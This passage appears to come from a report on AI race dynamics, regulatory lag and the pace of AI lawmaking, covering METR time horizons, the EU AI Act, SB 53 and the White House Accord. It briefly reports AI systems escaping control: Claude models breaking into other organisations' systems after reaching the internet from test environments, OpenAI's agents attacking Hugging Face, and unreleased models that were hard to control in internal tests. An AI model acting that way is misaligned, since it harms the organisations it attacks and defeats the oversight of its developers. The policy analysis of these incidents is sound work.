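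Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea, calling an AI takeover a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to ask for a rule that binds them all. But supporting such a rule in public is easy for a company and does not show that it would accept strict limits. Several companies signed the White House Accord that month, but it is voluntary.

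Evaluators inside companies could make a stronger agreement possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secret progress can undermine an agreement to pace development, and Amodei considers inside access the key to verifying one. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had begun evaluating it from the inside. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. These evaluators can check whether a company keeps its own safety promises, but companies do not yet share a limit on the pace of development that evaluators could enforce.

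Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would go further. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier developer. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and require them to meet safety thresholds before advancing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

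Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own, according to Scripps News. It seems willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too. The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur reports that no particular incident prompted this. With rivals only a few months apart, six weeks is substantial, and Anthropic's position in 2027 may show how much the delay set it back. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, considers such measures too weak.

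Companies may also be holding back their most capable models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models have been hard to control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

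A company can withhold a model and accept the lost revenue, so competition does not always force a release. But a withheld model can still speed up research inside the company, and people could lose control of it there too. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies delay sales but keep developing AI at full speed, customers will see a slowdown even though research has not slowed.

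### The fear of a rival state

Many supporters of racing think a rival state's victory would be worse than the danger of the race. Amodei partly agrees. He opposes a general pause because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to build a lead and then use part of that lead to make AI safe.

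Whether racing makes sense for a country depends largely on how bad its rival's victory would be. Suppose that racing raises the country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, but also raises the risk of a disaster for everyone from 10% to 30%. The country values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If it values the rival's safe victory at 0.5, racing is worth 0.63 on average and holding back is worth 0.675. If it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster, racing is worth 0.56 and holding back 0.45. These numbers are invented and apply only if the rival does not speed up in response. If it did, the country would take on extra risk without gaining much of an advantage.

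Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that an American lead would add much safety. The Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people intend, so it might not use a lead to ensure that it would. China might risk a war to avoid falling decisively behind, and an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. If nobody could control the superintelligence, it would hardly matter which country had built it.

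The fear of falling behind China is also a better argument against a long slowdown than against a short one. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. American companies could therefore probably all slow down by a few months and stay ahead, unless Chinese developers caught up unusually fast. A slowdown of several years would need China's cooperation.

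### Whether restraint protects incumbents

Leading companies might support safety rules to keep newcomers out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuseonx, applies this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with provisions that OpenAI's lobbyists support. Under the bill, licensed private assessors would judge whether the largest developers' safety plans are adequate. If very few assessors qualified, long waits could keep a company out of the market as effectively as a ban. But the requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending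 over three years, so at first it would burden the incumbents.

A rule can serve a company's interests and still make people safer. A remedy for racing has to make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, and a rule does this if it stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a race with fewer firms is also safer, but each of those firms would have more power. The experts in the Delphi study rated the concentration of power almost as severe as competition, at 3.47 against 3.49, and gave it a slightly higher chance of catastrophic harm.

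### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race may help to create one. They feared that the language of winning and losing would make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even if no race had begun. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good.

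American politicians have since adopted the language of racing. A commission advising Congress recommended in 2024 that the country start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find much less public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of this story of a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit when officials fear falling behind.

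The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world. China's public statements don't rule out that it is racing in secret. But the missile gap showed that a mistaken belief about a rival can lead to a real arms race, and China may speed up if it comes to believe that the United States is trying to win.

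China has publicly favoured international cooperation on AI, and in 2025 it proposed a global organisation for that purpose. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government tell an accident from an attack, though it would not slow AI development in either country.

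## Institutional lag and its critics

Careful companies would find it easier to stay careful if a rule also bound their rivals, so a lot depends on how quickly governments can write and enforce one. Long before computers existed, people worried that governments acted too slowly.

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term *cultural lag* for the delay between a change in material conditions, such as the spread of factories, and the change in laws and customs that adapts people to it. His main example was accidents at work. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Machines made accidents common, and Ogburn judged that by 1850–70 the United States needed laws making employers pay for injuries without a lawsuit over who was at fault. No state had such a law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 had one by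 1921. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century. If the accident rates of the 1910s also applied from 1870 to 1910, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents in that period.

Germany passed its law in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, and both used much the same machines as the United States. Much of the American delay therefore came from American institutions rather than the speed of the technology. The figure of half a century also depends partly on a judgment about when the law should have come. Ogburn chose 1870 partly because comparable census figures on occupations began that year.

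The legal scholar Gary Marchant described the modern version, the pacing problem, in 2011. Marchant argued that technology is speeding up while lawmaking is, if anything, slowing down, so some fields have obsolete rules and others have no real oversight. One of his examples was a lawsuit at the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the plaintiffs wrongly feared might destroy the Earth. The court refused to delay the machine's start and said the case could take several years to decide, so its judgment would have come too late if the plaintiffs had been right.

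### Where the time goes

An effective response usually requires five things:

1. **Noticing.** Somebody recognises that the technology has created a problem.
2. **Agreeing.** Enough people with influence accept that the problem is serious and settle on a remedy.
3. **Enacting.** A legislature or agency adopts a rule, and the courts let it stand. Judges struck down early accident compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York.
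4. **Building expertise.** A regulator hires people who understand the technology and can test it.
5. **Enforcing.** Inspectors, prosecutors or courts make companies comply.

These stages can overlap, and professional norms can sometimes take the place of a law. But speeding up one stage may achieve little. Passing a bill in six months instead of two years doesn't help much if the regulator then needs three years to hire engineers. Expertise is a particular problem for new technologies. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes a later article by Marchant, which says that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate any of these technologies comprehensively.

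If a rule takes three years to go from the first concern to the first inspection, and developers release a better model every four months, nine newer models will be out before anyone enforces the rule. The delay does no harm if the rule still fits those models and the danger has not yet arrived.

### Late rules and badly aimed rules

A rule can arrive on time and still be aimed at the wrong thing. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is wary of the popular image of a race between law and technology, because it treats each as something with a measurable level of progress. Nobody thinks legislators were late in failing to regulate railways before there were any, and an electric can opener needs no new law at all. Bennett Moses separates four problems that people tend to lump together:

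| Problem | Example | Lag or misfit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new activity needs a law of its own | Early railways endangered workers and people living nearby | Lag |
| Nobody knows how an existing law applies | Does data stored in a computer count as "writing"? | Lag, until a court decides |
| A law covers too much or too little | A limit on training compute misses models that improve by using more compute when they answer | Misfit |
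| A law's original justification no longer holds | Britain once required a person to walk ahead of a motor vehicle | Misfit |

Faster lawmaking helps with lag but can make misfit worse, because legislators who act early know less about what they are regulating.

Sometimes there is no rule because lawmakers do not want one. In the 1990s Congress and the Clinton administration deliberately left the internet lightly regulated. *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025) gives another example, a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from hampering the young human spaceflight industry. If lag were measured by the number of years without a rule, commercial spaceflight would show more than two decades of it, even though Congress intended that gap.

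Choosing not to regulate can also be a mistake, but it needs a different remedy from institutional lag, because more staff and quicker procedures will not produce a rule that the government opposes. The distinction matters for AI because much of the American debate is about whether to have new rules at all.

### Laws that already apply

Dickinson argues that general law covers a new AI capability from the first day, contrary to the lag argument's assumption that no law yet applies to it. A company that defrauds people with a chatbot has still committed fraud, and people injured by an AI system can sue. These principles have lasted because they do not mention any particular technology. Dickinson thinks new laws for new technologies should be "rare, modest, and general".

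The history of industrial accidents is a good test of this claim, because general law applied to factories from the start. An injured worker could sue for negligence. But from 1837 judges in Britain, and soon in America, developed defences that protected employers if the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. Some states later weakened these defences, yet New York's insurers still paid compensation for only about one in eight injuries reported to them. Judges adapted the general law, as Dickinson would expect, but for decades much of that adaptation made it harder for injured workers to win compensation.

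Bennett Moses argues that legislators can write a statute in neutral language that treats today's technologies fairly, but that no drafting technique guarantees the statute will suit later ones. She puts more trust in agencies, courts and law reform bodies that keep revising the rules.

Catastrophe is a harder problem for general law. Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and they deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $1 trillion loses the same $1 trillion whether it does $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion. General law can still deter the smaller failures that might lead to a large one, but it gives a company little reason to spend money preventing a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed what it could pay.

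### The case for waiting

Thierer thinks delay is often useful. He is a leading advocate of *permissionless innovation*, the principle that people should not need approval before they try something new. In comments to a House committee, he proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would block certain new AI rules, including state rules on the capabilities of frontier models. Existing laws would still apply. Legislators would find out which problems were real, and small companies would not have to comply with dozens of conflicting state laws. By Thierer's count, legislators across the United States introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025.

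Early rules can also do lasting damage. Dickinson warns that they may lock a technology into an immature form and favour big companies, which have the lobbyists to shape the rules. Agencies then find the rules hard to update because each change requires so much procedure. An article in The Dispatch compares waiting to holding a financial option, because a legislature that has not yet acted can still choose any rule.

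The argument for waiting is strong when the possible harm is limited. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year and would fully prevent a harm of 100. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and everyone will know within a year whether it is. If it is real, there is a 30% chance that the harm happens during that year. Waiting leads to an average harm of 6, which is less than the 10 the rule costs, so waiting is better. If the harm is 1,000, the average harm from waiting rises to 60, and acting is better.

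The answer changes again if lawmakers never repeal a mistaken rule. If an unnecessary rule lasts ten years, acting early leads to an average loss of 82, and waiting is better even when the harm is 1,000. At a harm of 10,000, acting early is better. So Thierer and his opponents can agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to act early, because they differ about how bad the worst outcome is and how easily governments correct their mistakes. An automatic expiry date would help governments remove mistaken rules.

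The example also assumes that people will learn what they need to know during a year of waiting, which is less likely if nobody has the means to find out. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise and legal powers while the danger is still uncertain, so that they can act quickly if it turns out to be real. This keeps more options open than waiting does, because a legislature without experts or information cannot use all the options it formally has. Some of those options also disappear while lawmakers wait, because of the Collingridge dilemma.

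### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether institutions need to keep up with AI capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a technology affects society only when people put it to use, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners had redesigned them around production lines. They argue that AI is following the same path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

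Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators insist on it and partly because it takes time to learn how a system fails. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

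More than a billion people now use AI. That weakens the institutional lag argument when it is applied to harms that come directly from using a chatbot, such as bad medical advice, because these harms don't depend on institutions reorganizing first. It is weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption of AI in software engineering exceptionally rapid, but they do not expect the profession to disappear. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they release software only moderately faster than before.

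Slow adoption also does not guarantee that institutions will use the time. American industry took decades to mechanise, and injured workers still waited half a century for compensation laws. Narayanan himself puts the adaptation of industries and laws last in the process, and calls it the most time-consuming step, in an interview with O’Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*

The biggest gap in the argument is harm that doesn't require wide adoption. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital does not have to retrain staff or persuade a cautious manager. A developer can lose control of a model during its own research, without having any customers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept the point about attackers, but say their case on misuse always depended on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and how well society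 can withstand attacks, rather than on slow adoption. Slow adoption may even help attackers, since hospitals, schools and power companies are likely to be slow to use AI for defence.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen these defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find weaknesses in public systems. They oppose licences for AI models and similar restrictions, partly because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. But they admit that stronger defences require competent policymaking across many agencies, which they think the United States does badly. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, where they agree with people who fear AI much more. This is good evidence of lag. The government's reluctance may explain part of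 the delay, but Kapoor and Narayanan put much of the blame on the accumulated procedures and vetoes that slow any policy.

The 2025 essay held that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but Narayanan has since identified a danger that arises in development. In September 2026 he still expected no sudden jump from automating individual tasks, because people would remain involved in the work between them. But he wrote that human control could break down if AI systems improved themselves in a fully closed loop, and he called that process a better target for regulation than the amount of compute. Such a loop could run inside one company, so slow adoption elsewhere would give legislators no extra time.

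### Asilomar, Covid-19 and robocalls

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some of them worried about creating dangerous microbes. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976, less than four years after the first published experiment, though no accident had forced anyone to act.

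The Asilomar scientists noticed the danger themselves, so they did not have to wait for a regulator to understand it. Few laboratories were involved, a single agency funded much of the American research, and few people stood to lose a fortune from a pause of several months. Frontier AI developers also know their technology better than any regulator, but they have far more money at stake. The Asilomar guidelines became looser from the late 1970s, as researchers grew more confident that most of the experiments were safe, which is evidence against the claim that early rules are permanent.

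The agreement had limits. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, though companies generally followed them. Congress debated a law but never passed one. The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then secretly expanding its germ warfare programme, which no voluntary agreement among Western scientists could stop.

Governments can also move fast after harm becomes visible. Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion within 16 days of the World Health Organization calling Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020. By early April, governments had told about half of humanity to stay at home. Many relied on existing emergency powers, which supports the idea of writing requirements for AI in advance.

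But thousands of people had already died by March, and the virus spread so quickly that short delays mattered. Where cases doubled every three days, a two-week delay meant about 25 times as many infections. Preparing for the next pandemic went at the usual speed, and the organisation's members did not adopt a treaty on it until May 2025. An AI disaster might get a response like the one to Covid-19 if it developed over months, but not if it was over in days.

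American law on automated phone calls shows why the date of a statute can be a poor measure of lag. Congress restricted such calls in 1991, years before cheap internet calling let people abroad dial millions of American numbers while hiding their own. Effective enforcement, however, came very late. Between 2015 and early 2019, the Federal Communications Commission imposed $208 million in fines on robocallers and collected $6,790.

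The same statute also supports Dickinson. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within three weeks, the commission confirmed that the 1991 law covered AI voices. It needed no new legislation, though it still had to catch the people who broke the law.

### What would count as evidence against lag

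An argument that treats every late, bad or missing rule as proof of lag cannot be disproved, so we learn very little from it. A fair test would start with a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew how their regulation would turn out. It would count against the argument if effective rules or norms usually arrived before the first serious harm. Asilomar and the treaty on ozone-depleting gases show that timely action is possible, but people remember them partly because they are unusual.

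For AI in particular, there are several things that should make a believer in lag less confident:

- Companies change or delay products because they fear lawsuits under laws that already exist.
- Legislatures quickly pass measures that most sides support, and regulators start enforcing them soon afterwards.
- Rules still cover the models they were meant to cover several years after they were written.
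- Governments respond faster as AI development speeds up.

The number of bills is not good evidence either way, since most bills never become law and many laws go unenforced. A few quiet years are also weak evidence, because the technology may not have been dangerous yet. Institutional lag should be judged by whether a response comes before the danger becomes widespread. If a dangerous ability reaches freely available models within a few months of first appearing, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, a regulator may be in time if it needs two months to respond but will be too late if it needs two years.

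## How fast rules for AI have been made

Binding AI laws have taken between one year and more than seven years to go from first draft to the date companies must comply. Of the main examples, the European Union has been the slowest and California the quickest, though California first spent most of 2024 on a bill that never became law.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and running power grids. General-purpose models, which have many uses, did not fit this scheme, and the draft barely mentioned them. Legislators added most of the rules for these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

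| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | National governments agree a position that covers general-purpose AI |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for the models behind chatbots |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators settle the main terms |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
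| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement becomes law |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys apply, a year late |

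TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, justified the postponement by saying that companies first needed standards and guidelines to follow. The bodies writing the technical standards had already missed their 2025 deadline. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich calls the original date practically impossible to meet.

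The EU's AI Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, while the amendment postponing its high-risk rules took only eight. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have applied.

The postponement left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, as the law firm Steptoe points out, so it is less relevant to catastrophe risk than the headlines suggested. Those duties require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks such as loss of control and help with weapons, and to report serious incidents. The postponed rules mostly concern harms such as unfair hiring. Even so, the duties most relevant to catastrophe risk took effect more than four years after the first draft, and they could not be enforced with fines until a year after that.

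### California, New York and Washington

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed the bill in less than seven months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

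Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement, and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

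The federal government has moved quickly both to regulate AI and to undo regulation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law overriding them. The White House published its recommendations for such a law in March 2026. A president's order cannot repeal a state law, so the California and New York laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. The federal FRONTIER Act was still a bill in late 2026.

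### METR's time horizon

To compare these dates with the progress of AI, we need a measure of capability that covers the same years. The best known comes from METR, which pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve that predicts an AI model's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes a human. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

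Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results for successive models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could measure reliably. Stronger models have come out since, and Benjamin Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best available ones, based on a broader index of ability.

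METR published longer and more open-ended tests on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had warned for the previous half year that it could not measure the strongest models reliably. During that time, a law that used METR's time horizon to decide which models were dangerous would have been unreliable for the strongest models.

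How fast the horizon doubles depends on the starting year. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Only 31 of the 228 tasks behind these estimates would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

### How many doublings each law took

The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied 1,564 days after the Commission's proposal. Dividing by 196 gives 8 doublings, or a 256-fold longer horizon. The same sum for the other laws gives:

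| Rule | Proposed | Applies | Months | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings at 131 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems, new date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
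| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The faster rate applies only to the years since 2023, so the right-hand column probably overstates the EU figures. The entries for future dates assume that the trend continues. California looks slower if the count starts with SB 1047, because the state then took 23 months to bring a law into effect, enough time for about five doublings at the faster rate.

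AI models improved quickly while the EU was making rules for them. GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, could manage tasks of about 30 seconds. Five days after the EU's duties for such models began to apply, OpenAI released GPT-5, which could manage tasks 360 times as long, or about three hours.

A law would have to go from proposal to application in a little over four months to keep within one doubling at the 131-day rate, and all of these took much longer. SB 53 may still be relevant after several doublings, because its requirements that developers assess catastrophic risks and describe their precautions make as much sense for a model with a 40-hour horizon as for one with a 40-minute horizon.

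### What the doublings leave out

A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its time horizon. It may hardly change over several doublings of the horizon, then jump when models learn one particular skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Danger can also rise while the horizon stays the same, for example when a model that already has the skill to break into systems gains internet access. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Claude models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 after they reached the internet from test environments.

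Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and o1, while the EU was finishing its Act, was in this easier range, and the doublings since then represent larger gains in capability.

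Success half the time is also a low standard for most work, an objection Gary Marcus makes to METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview falls to about 4 hours. But an attacker who can retry after each failure may not need a success rate above 50%, so the objection is stronger for jobs that need reliability than for some kinds of misuse.

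METR's original tasks are also tidier than real work, since a computer can check the answers. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's research and 9 minutes in Google's. Extrapolations from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long. In METR's November tests, models also did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

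AI agents have also improved quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it reached 35%, higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. The length of tasks the agents could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, less time than any of the laws took. The claim that AI changes a great deal while legislators write a law does not depend on METR's tasks, although the 256-fold figure does.

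Progress may also be speeding up. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that scores on the company's own index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If progress is speeding up, whatever the cause, a legislature that works at its usual speed would fall further behind each year.

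### Agreements reached in weeks

Some agreements between governments and companies have come much faster than any of these laws. President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

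The signatories agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

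The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. It does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. The omission was deliberate, since Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown.

The companies promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, which may lead to something stricter. OpenAI has since published figures on its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, and Sam Altman linked the idea to the accord and hoped for "common limits". Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but points out that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after its initial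 training and is hard to compare between companies.

International agreements have been similarly quick and loose. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

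Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be fast for the UN system, where the pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate.

The planned AI hotline between the United States and China is more modest, and governments have set up a hotline quickly before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. Neither side had to give up any weapons. The AI hotline would require just as little, so it could also be ready soon.

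### Speed and binding force

The quickest agreements are not binding, while the slowest of these laws, the AI Act, allows large fines. Part of the difference in speed comes from giving up binding force. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were turning them into law.

Some binding rules have been made quickly. In 2026 European legislators added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which had not been in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about a year after that proposal. Few people were willing to defend such systems in public. Biden's 2023 order bound companies within months, but a single signature was enough to end it. SB 53 took a year, after Wiener dropped the parts of SB 1047 that developers had fought hardest.

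The amount of opposition to a rule explains how fast it was made in these cases better than its binding force alone does. A rule can be made quickly if it costs powerful companies little or if few people will argue against it. The measures that would matter most in a race, such as required delays and limits on speed, are expensive for companies and unpopular with a government that wants to win, so they are unlikely to be adopted quickly in any form.

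### Governments and companies that want delay

Some of the delay is deliberate. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. The legislature had not been slow, and the bill was not held up by a shortage of staff or expertise. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in about three months, but the governor spent another six negotiating changes before signing it. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, named the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

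Lobbying and unreadiness are harder to separate as causes of delay in Europe. American and European technology companies pressed the Commission to ease the AI Act, and the US government raised concerns of its own. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites a count by two campaign groups in which 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The count shows who had access, but not whose arguments changed the law. The standards were also late, and the Commission would have lacked them even if no company had lobbied it.

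People who think the Act demands too much are also dissatisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

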